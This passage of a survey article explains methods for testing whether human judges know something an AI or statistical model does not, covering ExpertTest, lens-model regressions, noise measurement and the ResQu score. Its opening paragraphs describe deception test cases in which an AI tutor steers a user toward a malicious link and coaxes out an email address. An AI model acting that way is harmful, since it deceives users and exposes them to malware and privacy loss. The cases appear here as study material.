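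A second method split each question into smaller parts and used human help only on the parts where the AI's confidence was low. This worked fairly well for questions that required several separate facts, but it failed on all 17 deception cases in the low-confidence test set. In one, an AI tutor talked about gardening while trying to get the user to click on a malicious link. The method turned the conversation into ten subtasks about things like weeds and groundcover plants. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously, which people may well have been able to judge.

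The study is a limited test of what humans can add. The participants were not experts, and specialists might have known more of the answers that the AI lacked, particularly in science. Xu and colleagues used a single small model, and people may complement other models better or worse. Participants could also consult other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on them exclusively, so some of the "human" answers may not have been independent of AI.

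There are some hints of a better way to choose between human and AI answers. In the fact-finding task, all 12 questions that only the humans got right needed a single lookup, while those that only the AI got right required chaining several facts together. In another deception task, people noticed attempts to manipulate the user socially, such as coaxing out a researcher's email address, while the AI noticed technical threats such as suspicious links. A system could use differences like these to send each type of question to whoever handles it better, without relying on stated confidence. But Xu and colleagues found these patterns by reading through the disagreements afterwards, and in most of the other tasks they had only 5 to 14 cases where the humans alone were right. The patterns have yet to be tested on new questions.

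## How can one test whether the human knows something the model does not?

Suppose 100 patients have charts that are identical in everything a model uses, so the model has to make the same recommendation for all of them, and it recommends sending them home. A doctor admits 50 of them, so her disagreement rate is 50%. Over the next month, 40 of the 100 do badly. If she had admitted 20 of those 40 and sent the other 20 home, her decisions were unrelated to who was in danger. If she had admitted 30 and sent 10 home, her disagreement rate would still be 50%, but she could tell some of these patients apart when the model couldn't.

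Statisticians describe the even split as conditional independence. With X for the model's inputs, Y for the outcome and Ŷ for the human's judgement, they write:

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

To test for private information, one assumes that the human's judgement does not help someone who already knows X predict the outcome, then checks whether the data contradict this assumption.

X can also stand for just the model's prediction instead of its inputs. Suppose that very low and very high blood pressure are both dangerous, but a model flags only low readings and gives everyone else the same risk. A doctor who looks only at blood pressure can add to that model's predictions by flagging high readings, but she uses no information beyond the reading, so a better model could replace her. Conditioning on the prediction therefore tests whether the human adds to this particular model, while conditioning on the inputs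 tests whether she could add to any model built on them.

### Regression tests

Psychologists worked on this problem long before machine learning. In Egon Brunswik's lens model, a person judges something she can't observe directly, such as a disease, through cues like symptoms and test results. Ledyard Tucker gave the lens model equation its usual form in 1964. It requires two linear regressions on the same cues, one predicting the outcome and the other predicting the person's judgement. Then:

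r = G Rₑ Rₛ + C √(1 − Rₑ²) √(1 − Rₛ²)

Here r is the correlation between the judgements and the outcomes. Rₑ measures how well the cues predict the outcomes, Rₛ how well they predict the judgements, and G how closely the two regressions' predictions match. C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained.

Suppose Rₑ is 0.8, Rₛ is 0.7 and G is 0.9. The correlation between judgements and outcomes is 0.50 if C is zero and 0.63 if C is 0.3. In both cases the cues leave 51% of the variance in the person's judgements unexplained, so she departs from the cues equally often and equally far. Only C measures whether those departures are correlated with the part of the outcome that the cues don't explain.

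Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch applied the same idea to business in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition* (1990). Managers and statistical models had each forecast catalogue sales of fashion items and how many shoppers would redeem coupons. To measure a manager's intuition, Blattberg and Hoch regressed the manager's forecasts on the variables in the model and kept the residual, the part that those variables couldn't explain. The residual is an imperfect measure of intuition because it also contains noise and mistakes, but it helped to predict the results. On average, combining the model's and manager's forecasts explained 9 percentage points more of the variance than the better of the two did alone.

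Economists who compare forecasts often regress the outcome on both of them:

outcome = a + b × model's forecast + c × human's forecast + error

The coefficient c is how much higher the outcome tends to be when the human's forecast is one unit higher and the model's is the same. If c is zero, the model's forecast is said to encompass the human's, which has nothing to add in a linear combination. If c is negative, the human tends to depart from the model in the wrong direction. In the earlier example of six patients, c is 0.64, and it rises to 1.70 if patient 4 has a bad outcome instead of a good one. (Six patients are far too few for a real estimate.)

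The size of c can mislead, because it depends on the scale of the human's forecasts. If she exaggerated every forecast tenfold, c would fall to a tenth of its value, although she would know exactly as much as before. A better measure of what she adds is the reduction in squared error from including her forecast:

reduction = c² × (variance of the part of her forecast that the model's forecast can't explain)

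The variance measures disagreement with constant differences removed, and c² reflects how relevant that disagreement is to the outcome. Tan and colleagues multiply the two to decide which aspects of a conference paper a human should judge. The rule based on predicted disagreement leaves out relevance and did worse in their study. Choosing aspects by relevance alone, measured by the size of the coefficient, did even worse. It was significantly worse than choosing at random in 11 of 18 set-ups, probably because an aspect can have a large coefficient and still hardly vary from paper to paper. With three aspects per paper, the product rule chose the same three every time: whether the evidence supported the claims, originality, and significance.

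All these regressions are linear, so a human who notices a curve or an interaction that a linear model misses can pass the test without knowing anything that isn't in the inputs.

### Swapping the human's answers

In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require a model of the outcome or of the human. They call it ExpertTest, and it works like this:

1. Find pairs of cases that are as similar as possible in the model's inputs.
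2. Add up the human's errors on these cases, for example by counting wrong decisions.
3. Toss a coin for each pair. If it lands heads, exchange the human's two answers, but leave the outcomes where they are. Add up the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times, say 1,000. The p-value is roughly the share of these shuffled datasets in which the human makes fewer errors than she really did, with ties settled at random.

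If the model has the same data on two patients and the doctor has no other information about them, chance determines which of her two answers went to which patient. Swapping the answers should then raise her accuracy as often as it lowers it. If swapping nearly always lowers it, she was telling apart patients with identical data. A p-value of 0.003 means that a doctor with no other information would do at least this well by luck about three times in a thousand.

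For yes-or-no decisions, most pairs don't affect the result. Swapping the doctor's decisions about two patients changes the number of errors only if the decisions differed and the patients had different outcomes. In those pairs, she was either right about both patients or wrong about both.

Alur and colleagues ran the test on the 3,617 emergency-room patients from the first section, matching them on the nine inputs to the Glasgow-Blatchford Score.

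| Pairs | Doctors had them the right way round | Wrong way round | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | below 0.001 |

In all but the last row, the two patients in every pair had identical inputs. With 1,000 pairs, 44 affected the result, and in 42 of them the doctors had admitted the patient who did badly and discharged the one who didn't. If the doctors had no private information, each of these pairs would be like a coin toss, and the chance of 42 or more heads in 44 tosses is about six in 100 billion.

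The doctors' caution doesn't explain this, because in each of the 44 pairs an exchange would either add one missed patient and one needless admission or remove one of each. The result is therefore the same however much worse one thinks it is to miss a patient than to admit one needlessly.

But "private" covers everything outside the nine inputs, including facts that would be easy to record. For example, the patients came from three hospitals. If one had sicker patients and also admitted more of them, the doctors could do well on the test without judging any individual patient well. One could check this by adding the hospital to the model's inputs. The test also doesn't show where the information came from, so a doctor who got it from another AI system would pass.

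### Why a less accurate human can pass

The doctors were much less accurate than a simple rule based on the score, yet they passed ExpertTest easily. They sent home only about 14% of patients, but very few of those did badly, even when their records looked the same as those of patients in danger. The test detects this selection. The many needless admissions lower the doctors' accuracy, but exchanging the decisions within a pair changes nothing if both patients were admitted.

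Alur and colleagues also simulated the expert from the first section who reduces each factor to its sign. Her mean squared error was 2.67, compared with 1.33 for the model. Even after they rescaled her predictions to fit the outcomes as well as possible, her error was 1.92. ExpertTest still detected her private information in 94% of the simulated datasets. When they matched cases on that information too, so that she had nothing left to add, the test gave a false positive in 3%.

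Tan and colleagues found something similar with real reviewers. In one check, they used a single reviewer's judgements to predict the paper's average score from its other reviewers. These predictions were less accurate than those from the language model's scores alone in five of six set-ups. Combining the reviewer's judgements with the model's scores still improved on the model alone.

A human can improve on the best possible model built from the same inputs only if they have private information. (Without it, they could still improve on a worse model by making better use of those inputs.) But private information doesn't guarantee a joint gain, because someone still has to extract it. If the hospital let doctors overrule the score whenever they liked, it would get all their needless admissions along with their well-chosen discharges. With enough data, ExpertTest can also detect knowledge too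 slight to be worth using, since a p-value doesn't measure how much the human knows.

### How much the information is worth

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* offers a measure of the amount, which it calls agent-complementary information value. For a human working with an AI, it is:

value of the human's information = R(AI's predictions and human's decisions) − R(AI's predictions)

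R is the average payoff of an ideal decision maker who sees the information in brackets, knows how it relates to the outcome, and always takes the best action. The measure is the most that someone else could gain from the human's decisions, so she doesn't have to be ideal herself.

In the previous section's example of fifteen patients, with one point for each correct answer, the best possible score is 12 using the model's probabilities alone and 13 using the model's and the doctor's together. The doctor's information therefore adds one correct answer in fifteen.

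With real data, nobody knows exactly how predictions relate to outcomes, so the researcher has to estimate the relationship. She trains one statistical model to predict the outcome from the AI's predictions, and a second to predict it from both the AI's predictions and the human's decisions. For each case, she works out the best action under each model, and she averages the difference in payoff. She should do this on cases not used for training, because a flexible model can fit noise in the training data, which would make the human's decisions seem informative even if they aren't.

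The value of what the human knows depends on the payoffs. If a doctor knows something that lowers a patient's estimated risk from 60% to 40%, that knowledge is worth nothing to a hospital that admits everyone above 20%, though ExpertTest might still detect it.

One of the paper's applications, deepfake detection, used judgements by 5,524 people about whether videos were genuine or fake. The available information value was everything one could get from the AI's predictions, the human decisions and seven features of the videos, such as blurriness or a flickering face. The AI's predictions carried about 65% of that value, and people's unaided decisions carried about 15%.

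Both percentages describe one judge alone, either people or the AI, so the 15% does not measure what people add to the AI. People could add anything from nothing, if the AI's predictions already reflected everything they noticed, to 35%, which is all that remained. There is some evidence that people and the AI relied on different things. Knowing whether a face flickered would have improved the human decisions more than the AI's predictions, while knowing whether the video showed someone with dark skin would have improved the AI's predictions more.

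People who saw the AI's predictions before deciding made decisions worth only about 30% of the total, less than half the value of the predictions. They therefore left most of the complementarity potential unused.

A study of chest X-rays using the same framework gives more direct evidence that humans can add something. Radiologists' written reports added value to the predictions of all five image models tested, and the models added value to the reports.

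An online experiment showed that people may use little of the information available to them. The 421 participants estimated house prices, first alone and then with one of two AI models. The models were about equally accurate, but one also used two features that the experimenters had made unintelligible to participants. By the paper's measure, this model's information was more than twice as valuable to participants as the other's, but their average errors fell by 6.2 percentage points with it and 6.0 with the other. When the screen highlighted the features that gave participants new information, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points.

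### Close matches and enough data

ExpertTest is reliable only if the paired cases really are alike. Alur and colleagues prove a limit on how often it wrongly reports private information:

chance of a false positive ≤ α + Lε + 1/(K + 1)

Here α is the chosen significance level, L is the number of pairs and K is the number of shuffled datasets. If two patients are identical and the doctor has no private information, the chance that her two answers fell the way they did, rather than swapped, is exactly one half. ε is the largest deviation of this chance from one half in any pair. Even a small ε can matter because it is multiplied by the number of pairs, so with 100 pairs and an ε of 0.001, the limit rises by 10 percentage points.

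In one simulation, the human used only the same three inputs as the model. When ExpertTest paired all 500 cases, including poor matches, it wrongly detected private information every time. The cases in a poorly matched pair have different inputs, so the human is right to give them different predictions. Swapping those predictions makes them less accurate, which the test treats as evidence of private information.

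Using only the closest pairs avoids the problem but leaves less data. In another simulation, an expert who ordered 60% of pairs correctly had an 80% chance of passing with 1,200 cases, from which the test used 150 pairs. With 200 cases, the expert had to order about 75% of pairs correctly to have the same chance. A negative result in a small study is therefore weak evidence that the human knows nothing the model does not. The simulated conditions were also favorable, because every pair affected the result, while only 44 of 1,000 did in the hospital. At that rate, getting 150 pairs that affect the result would take about 3,400 pairs, or 6,800 patients.

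The hospital study found so many identical patients because the score sorts blood values and other measurements into a few broad categories. No two X-rays are identical, so Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, instead group images that no model can usefully tell apart. They choose a class of models, such as a type of neural network, and look for groups of patients within which every model's predictions have almost no covariance with the outcome. They then check whether the doctors' judgements covary with the outcome within a group.

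If so, a simple regression on the doctor's judgement within that group has a lower squared error than any model in the class. The improvement is at least four times the squared covariance, minus a small allowance for imperfect grouping. The factor of four arises because the regression explains variance equal to the squared covariance divided by the variance of the doctor's judgements, and judgements between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above a quarter. The regression ignores the doctor in groups where the covariance is zero, so this method uses her judgement only where it helps. Human judgement could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients with a possible collapsed lung.

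The result depends on the chosen class of models. A doctor might pass because she has examined the patient, or because she reads the image in a way that none of these models can. In the second case, a better type of model might make her judgement redundant.

### Missing and unreliable outcomes

All of these tests compare judgements with recorded outcomes, so errors in the records can make the results wrong. Errors are most damaging when they depend on the human's decision. In the emergency-room study, an urgent procedure could count as a bad outcome only for admitted patients, and the researchers could see whether discharged patients came back only if they returned to the same hospital system. If a discharged patient got worse and went somewhere else, the doctor's decision would look correct.

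The researchers argue that this hospital system treats most patients in the region, and that a separate specialist usually decides on urgent procedures. The result can also tolerate many errors in the outcomes. By a rough calculation, at least 26 outcomes among the 1,000 identical pairs would have to be wrong, all in the doctors' favour, before chance became a plausible explanation.

The test can also mislead when the outcome is itself a human opinion. Tan and colleagues try to predict reviewers' average scores, so a reviewer in their study "knows something" if she agrees with other reviewers, whether or not they are right about the paper. Their main analysis also took the human judgements from the same reviews that supplied the scores. When they instead used one reviewer's text to predict the other reviewers' scores, human judgements on two aspects recovered 86% to 94% of the possible improvement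 over the language model, compared with 92% to 96% in the main analysis. The chest X-ray study avoided this circularity by using blood tests as the outcome. When no outcome exists, some methods condition on a language model's labels instead, but this can't show that the human's information is accurate.

Often the human's decision determines whether the outcome is observed. A bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them, and a court finds out whether defendants return for trial only if it releases them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It leaves ExpertTest with no usable pairs, because a pair affects the result only if the human made different decisions about the two cases and both outcomes are known. When a bank lends to one applicant and rejects the other, the rejected applicant's outcome is always missing. Counting rejected applicants as people who would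 have defaulted doesn't help, since it makes every rejection correct by definition.

The bank could solve this by lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally reject. Courts can't easily do this, but some assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used this to study bail decisions in New York City. Lenient judges release some defendants whom strict judges would have jailed, so the records of their cases provide some evidence of how those people behave when free. Another option is to have people write down their predictions but to base the decisions on some other rule.

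### Decisions that change the outcome

ExpertTest assumes that the human's judgement has no effect on the outcome. This is reasonable for a weather forecast, or for a diagnosis of a disease that the patient already has, but it fails when the judgement is meant to help someone.

*Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted the test for college advising at Georgia State University. An algorithm warned advisers about students at risk, and the advisers met students and decided how to intervene. The cleaned data covered 424 students and 3,507 meetings. For each of 20 types of intervention, such as recommending a class schedule, the researchers tested whether its use was related to later results among students with similar administrative records.

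Five of the 20 passed after correction for the number of tests. Recommending a schedule was associated with students re-enrolling the next term, and making a degree plan was associated with high grades. Correcting a schedule, discussing problems with progress towards a degree, and telling the student to make an appointment were associated with lower grades.

An invented example shows why these results are hard to interpret. An adviser makes degree plans for 100 of 200 students with identical records. Of those 100, 60 get high grades, compared with 40 of the other 100. She may have chosen the students at random and the plans helped, or she may have chosen students she could tell were doing well and the plans did nothing. The data would be the same in both cases, but she has private information only in the second, and she doesn't use it there to help anyone. The way an adviser selects students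 can also make help look like harm. If she finds students in serious trouble and raises their chance of high grades from 20% to 40%, they will still do worse than students who never needed her.

Schechtman and colleagues call an action expertly targeted if it helps the student, if the adviser chose it because of information that the algorithm lacks, and if it works better because of that choice. They prove that records of inputs, actions and outcomes can't establish this on their own. Under a mild assumption, expert targeting produces a statistical relationship between action and outcome, but so can other things. For instance, students who ask for help with next term's schedule are probably already planning to return.

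The five types made up 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions, so the study estimates that about two thirds of the advisers' interventions were plausibly expertly targeted. This figure is better read as an upper limit for those five types, since it counts every use of a type that passed. Some expert interventions of other types may have gone undetected because they were rare.

In a randomised trial, the programme raised graduation rates at Georgia State by 7 percentage points after six years. But the trial randomised only who entered the programme, not which interventions they received, so it doesn't show whether the advisers' choices caused the increase. The researchers also read the comments that advisers wrote after meetings, which mention money problems, career goals and personal circumstances. One adviser arranged classes in nearby buildings for a student who couldn't walk far. The comments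 are good evidence that advisers used information the algorithm didn't have. Testing whether using it helped would take a different experiment, in which advisers choose an intervention for each student and a random draw decides whether the student receives it or one chosen from the administrative records alone.

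## How much of the gap is random variation in human judgement?

The tests in the previous section all need outcomes. Noise is easier to measure, because we can have the same person judge the same case twice. If a doctor reads a patient's chart in March and estimates the risk at 30%, then rereads it in June and estimates 50%, nothing about the patient or the model explains the change.

### Judging the same case twice

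Suppose a model always gives the same answer, m, to a given case. The human's answer, h, is her usual answer, s, plus noise that averages zero and has variance v. Her usual answer is the average she would give over many fresh attempts. Over those attempts:

average of (h − m)² = (s − m)² + v

The first term on the right is the stable difference between her and the model. Two of her answers to the same case, h₁ and h₂, contain the same s, so it cancels when one subtracts them. Only noise remains, and because both answers contribute some, the average squared difference is 2v. Therefore:

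noise = half the mean of (h₁ − h₂)²

stable difference = mean squared gap − noise

In this invented example, a doctor estimates the risk of five patients from their charts, then repeats the estimates two months later. All figures are in percentage points.

| Patient | Model | Doctor, first time | Doctor, second time | Squared gap, first time | Squared gap, second time | Squared difference between her answers |
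|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 40 | 30 | 400 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| 3 | 70 | 90 | 70 | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| 4 | 30 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 400 | 900 |
| 5 | 60 | 80 | 90 | 400 | 900 | 100 |
| Mean | | | | 280 | 300 | 380 |

The mean squared gap over both rounds is 290. Half of 380 is 190, so noise makes up about two thirds of the gap and the stable difference is 100. Multiplying her two gaps for each patient and averaging the products gives the same 100. Patients 1 and 5, whom she placed above the model both times, increase this average. Patients 2 and 4, whom she placed once above the model and once below, reduce it. (Five patients are too few for a real estimate. With normally distributed noise, the standard error would be about 63% of the noise itself, compared with 10% for 200 patients.)

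The stable part of the gap may reflect a habit rather than knowledge. This doctor's ten answers average 11 points higher than the model's, and a habit of adding 10 points to every answer would be enough to produce a stable difference of 100.

If the hospital averaged her two answers for each patient, the mean squared gap would fall from 290 to 195, because averaging two answers halves the noise. She would appear to contribute a third less, although she would know as much as before and her estimates would probably be more accurate.

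A language model that picks its words partly at random also varies from one run to the next. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* uses five separate forecasts from each model on each of 965 questions. Researchers can use repeated runs like these to estimate the model's noise in the same way and subtract it too. If two runs of the model in the example had a mean squared difference of 20, its noise would be 10, and the gap of 290 would consist of 190 from the doctor's noise, 10 from the model's and 90 from stable differences. This works only if the two kinds of noise are unrelated, so the doctor must not see the model's answer.

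### When the calculation goes wrong

The calculation assumes that the first answer doesn't influence the second. A doctor who remembers writing 40% will tend to write 40% again, which hides noise and makes the stable part look larger. In *Measuring the Crowd Within*, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) asked 428 people general-knowledge questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, then asked for a second guess either immediately or three weeks later. Averaging a person's two guesses reduced the error in both groups, but it helped more after three weeks, probably because people stick close to their first guess while they remember it.

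The noise in the two readings also has to be independent. If the doctor reads both copies of a chart at the end of the same night shift, tiredness may raise both estimates, and the calculation will count the shared increase as part of her usual answer. Leaving time between the readings helps, but makes drift more likely. If she learns about a new guideline in between, her change of mind will count as noise, even though she would now give the new answer every time.

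Private information also makes noise harder to measure. Noise is easiest to study with records and images, because researchers can show a doctor the same chart twice, but she can't examine the same patient twice in the same condition. If she happens to ask a patient about blood thinners on one occasion but not on another, her judgements may differ for a reason that is relevant to the outcome. The calculation would then count useful information as noise.

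### How much experts vary

In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-Based Estimates of Software Development Effort* (2007), Stein Grimstad and Magne Jørgensen had seven experienced software professionals estimate how long 60 programming tasks would take. Over three months, each of them estimated six of the tasks twice. The two estimates differed by 71% on average, and their correlation was 0.7.

A correlation of 0.7 means that about 30% of the variance in the estimates was noise. Noise can be a much larger share of the gap, because the gap leaves out everything on which the person and the model agree. This share grows as the model gets better at predicting what the person usually thinks. For example, suppose noise is 30% of the variance in someone's estimates, and a model matches her usual answers so well that the stable difference between them is only 10% of the variance. Noise would then be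 three quarters of the gap.

Forensic examiners are more consistent. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* (2012), Bradford Ulery and colleagues gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of fingerprints that they had already compared about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89% of their decisions that two prints came from the same person and 90% of their decisions that they didn't. Most of the changes were to "inconclusive". The examiners repeated none of the four decisions that had wrongly matched prints from different people, but they repeated 30% of the decisions that had wrongly ruled out a match, so some errors were stable.

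For yes-or-no decisions scored as 1 and 0, the mean squared gap is the disagreement rate, and the noise is half the rate at which people contradict themselves. Daniel Kahneman writes in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that experienced radiologists who classify chest X-rays as normal or abnormal contradict themselves 20% of the time when they see the same image again. Noise would then account for 10 percentage points of the radiologists' disagreement rate with any model that always gives the same answer for the same image.

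### Differences between people

Organisations often measure the gap across many employees who each handle different cases, so it also includes stable differences between people. Suppose one doctor always puts the risk 10 points above the model's estimate and another always puts it 10 points below. Half the squared difference between their answers is 200, but neither doctor's judgement is noisy, since each would give the same answer again. Asking a second person therefore can't replace asking the same person twice.

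In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a survey from around 1980 in which 208 US federal judges set sentences for the same 16 invented cases. The average sentence was 7 years, and two randomly chosen judges differed by an average of 3.8 years on the same case. About half of the variance between judges arose because some were harsher overall, and the other half because they ranked the cases differently. Some of that second half may have been variation in the same judge from one occasion to another, but nobody can tell how much, because each judge saw each case only once.

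The book calls all of this noise, since a defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge hears the case. That makes sense for judging a court's fairness. But when measuring what people add to a model, it would be a mistake to subtract the differences between people automatically, because one of them may know something the others don't.

### Models of the judge

Another way to study noise is to replace a person with a model of that person. In judgemental bootstrapping, a researcher regresses someone's judgements on the cues they saw, then uses the regression's predictions instead of the judgements. The regression never sees the outcomes and learns only to imitate the judge. Surprisingly, it often predicts the outcomes better than the judge does. (The method has nothing to do with the statistical resampling technique of the same name.)

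Lewis Goldberg's *Man versus Model of Man* (1970) compared 29 clinical psychologists with models of their judgements. The psychologists had used personality tests to judge whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. Their judgements had an average correlation of 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the models. Another early study found a larger difference when it asked 98 graduate students to predict other students' grades from ten pieces of information. The graduate students' predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, compared with 0.50 for their models, and every graduate student did worse than their own model.

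The usual explanation is that the model applies the judge's own policy without the noise. If a psychologist gives a test scale more weight on some days than on others, the regression uses roughly the average weight every time.

A model of a judge can predict outcomes better than the judge does even when her departures from it carry information, so the model's better performance doesn't show that those departures are just inconsistency. In the lens model equation from the previous section, the correlation between the model of the judge and the outcome is G × Rₑ, which is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72, with the same numbers as before. The judge's own correlation was lower, at 0.50 if her departures from the model were unrelated to the outcome (C = 0) and 0.63 if they carried information about it (C = 0.3). She would need a C above 0.50 to predict better than the model, because her departures contain so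 much noise along with the information.

When C is 0.3, the best prediction of the outcome combines the model of the judge with her departures from it, giving the departures a small weight. This raises the correlation from 0.72 to 0.74. An organisation that replaced the judge with her model would predict better than before, but it would lose the small amount of useful information in her departures.

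In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes reports that models with random weights did about as well as the models of the judges, provided the direction of each cue's effect was correct. The random models had an average correlation of 0.30 with Goldberg's diagnoses and 0.51 with the students' grades. So bootstrapping seems to work mainly because a formula treats every case the same way, and the particular weights it takes from the judge seem to matter little.

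### Bias, information and noise

A forecaster can be perfectly consistent and still react to things that have no bearing on the outcome. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, therefore count all variation unrelated to the outcome as noise, as in the first section. They explain this with a game in which a researcher tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. A forecaster who knows nothing about how the coin landed should say 25%.

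The table compares three of their forecasters with a model that always predicts 25%. Information is the covariance between the forecasts and the outcome, and noise is the rest of the variance in the forecasts.

| What the forecaster hears | Forecasts | Mean squared gap from the model | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 |
| An unrelated toss that she takes for the first | 0% or 50% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 |
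| One real toss and one unrelated toss that she takes for the other | 0% or 100% | 0.1875 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |

The first two forecasters are equally far from the model, but the first differs from it only because of information and the second only because of noise. The third is three times as far from the model as the first but knows no more. Having the second forecaster judge the same case twice wouldn't reveal her noise, because she would give the same answer if she heard the same unrelated toss again, so detecting this kind of noise requires comparing forecasts with outcomes.

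The full bias–information–noise model applies the same idea to real events. It assumes that an event happens if the sum of all the signals relevant to it, Z\*, is above zero. A forecaster has an interpretation of the signals, Z, which may be incomplete or wrong. Then:

- bias = average of Z − average of Z\*
- information = covariance of Z and Z\*
- noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z\*

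Z and Z\* are not observable, so the researchers estimate these quantities from forecasts and outcomes on many questions. They assume that Z and Z\* are normally distributed and that forecasters are unaware of their own bias and noise. Forecasters who were aware of their bias and noise would correct for them, and their forecasts would be indistinguishable from those of someone with less information but no bias or noise. The estimates describe the average member of a group, so they don't show how noisy a particular person is.

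Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers forecast geopolitical events, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. The main analysis used forecasts from 30 days before the answer was known and measured error with the Brier score, the mean squared error of the probabilities. For untrained forecasters who worked alone, noise accounted for about 50% of the error, bias for 33% and missing information for 16%.

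Noise was also the largest source of the differences between groups. A tutorial on probability, designed to reduce biases, lowered the error of people who worked alone from 0.21 to 0.19, almost entirely by reducing noise. "Superforecasters", whom the organisers had selected for their earlier results and put into teams, had an error of 0.08, compared with 0.19 for untrained individuals on the same questions. Lower noise explained about half of this difference, lower bias about a third, and better information about 17%.

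These percentages are shares of forecasting error, so they don't imply that noise makes up half of the gap between people and a model. They also depend on how noise is defined in the statistical model used to estimate them. That definition includes overconfidence, for example, although a person who is always overconfident makes a predictable mistake that could be corrected. Satopää and colleagues accept that the noise term might also include systematic effects missing from their model, though their method recovered the true values reasonably well in simulations, even when the simulated data violated some of its assumptions.

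The follow-up study *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) examined ways to combine forecasts from several people. In that study, simple averaging worked almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets also reduced bias and made better use of information.

### A score that counts noise as contribution

The Responsibility Quantification model, or ResQu, is the most developed attempt to put a number on the human's share in a joint decision. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define human responsibility as:

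Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final action, and Y is everything the automation measured, inferred and recommended. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For an action that happens with probability p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit when p is one half and 0 when the action is certain. H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the action that remains after Y is known, so the score is the share of the original uncertainty that remains.

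A human who decides every case by flipping a fair coin gets the maximum score, 1. The machine's recommendation doesn't help predict her action, so the uncertainty is 1 bit with or without it, and the score is 1/1. A human who works out the right answer to every case without seeing the machine's output scores 0 if the machine is also always right and both answers are equally common. Her answer can be predicted exactly from the machine's, which reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0, so the score is 0/1.

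The problem remains when the machine is imperfect. The next table assumes that the machine is right 90% of the time, that both answers are equally common, and that errors are equally likely in either direction.

| How the human decides | Disagrees with the machine | Accuracy | ResQu score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the machine | 0% | 90% | 0 |
| Always does the opposite | 100% | 10% | 0 |
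| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Overrides a random tenth of cases | 10% | 82% | 0.47 |
| Overrides only the machine's mistakes | 10% | 100% | 0.47 |

The last two people have the same score, although one makes the system worse and the other makes it perfect. (Someone who admits every patient has no score at all, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero.)

Douer and Meyer call the score comparative causal responsibility, meaning the human's unique share in determining what the system does. They don't present it as a measure of accuracy. A score of 1 for the coin flipper is defensible under that definition, because her coin decides every case. They attribute all the remaining uncertainty to the human because they assume that the system has no internal noise. They also assume that the system's behaviour is stable over time, and advise caution where it isn't.

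But they also propose the score as a measure of meaningful human involvement, on the premise that meaningful control requires some causal responsibility. Even if it does, that doesn't make causal responsibility sufficient, so a high score doesn't show that the control is meaningful. A low score is ambiguous too. The person who independently matches a perfect machine scores 0 because the machine would have produced the same decisions without her, even though she would have made them without its help.

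The main calculations assume a perfectly rational human who knows how good the machine is, so they leave out the coin flipper. This person gives her own judgement only as much weight as its accuracy justifies. The score then rises with her ability and falls with the machine's, dropping below 20% when the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects.

Douer and Meyer (2019) found in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* that real people are not so rational. They asked 60 students to act as quality inspectors and decide from the height of a rectangle whether a product was defective. A red or green light showed an automated system's verdict. The experimenters set the sensitivity of both the student and the system, meaning how well each could tell good products from defective ones. A system with a sensitivity of 1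 was right 69% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 2.3 was right 87%.

| Student's sensitivity | System's sensitivity | Score of a rational human | Measured score | Best possible joint sensitivity | Joint sensitivity achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

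In the second row, students with low sensitivity worked with the good system. They scored nearly four times as high as a rational person would have, but they would have made better decisions by ignoring the rectangles and copying the light. So most of their measured "contribution" made the decisions worse. Douer and Meyer attribute this mainly to overconfidence, since the students adjusted their standards too little in response to the light. Random variation may also have played a part, but the score can't separate the two.

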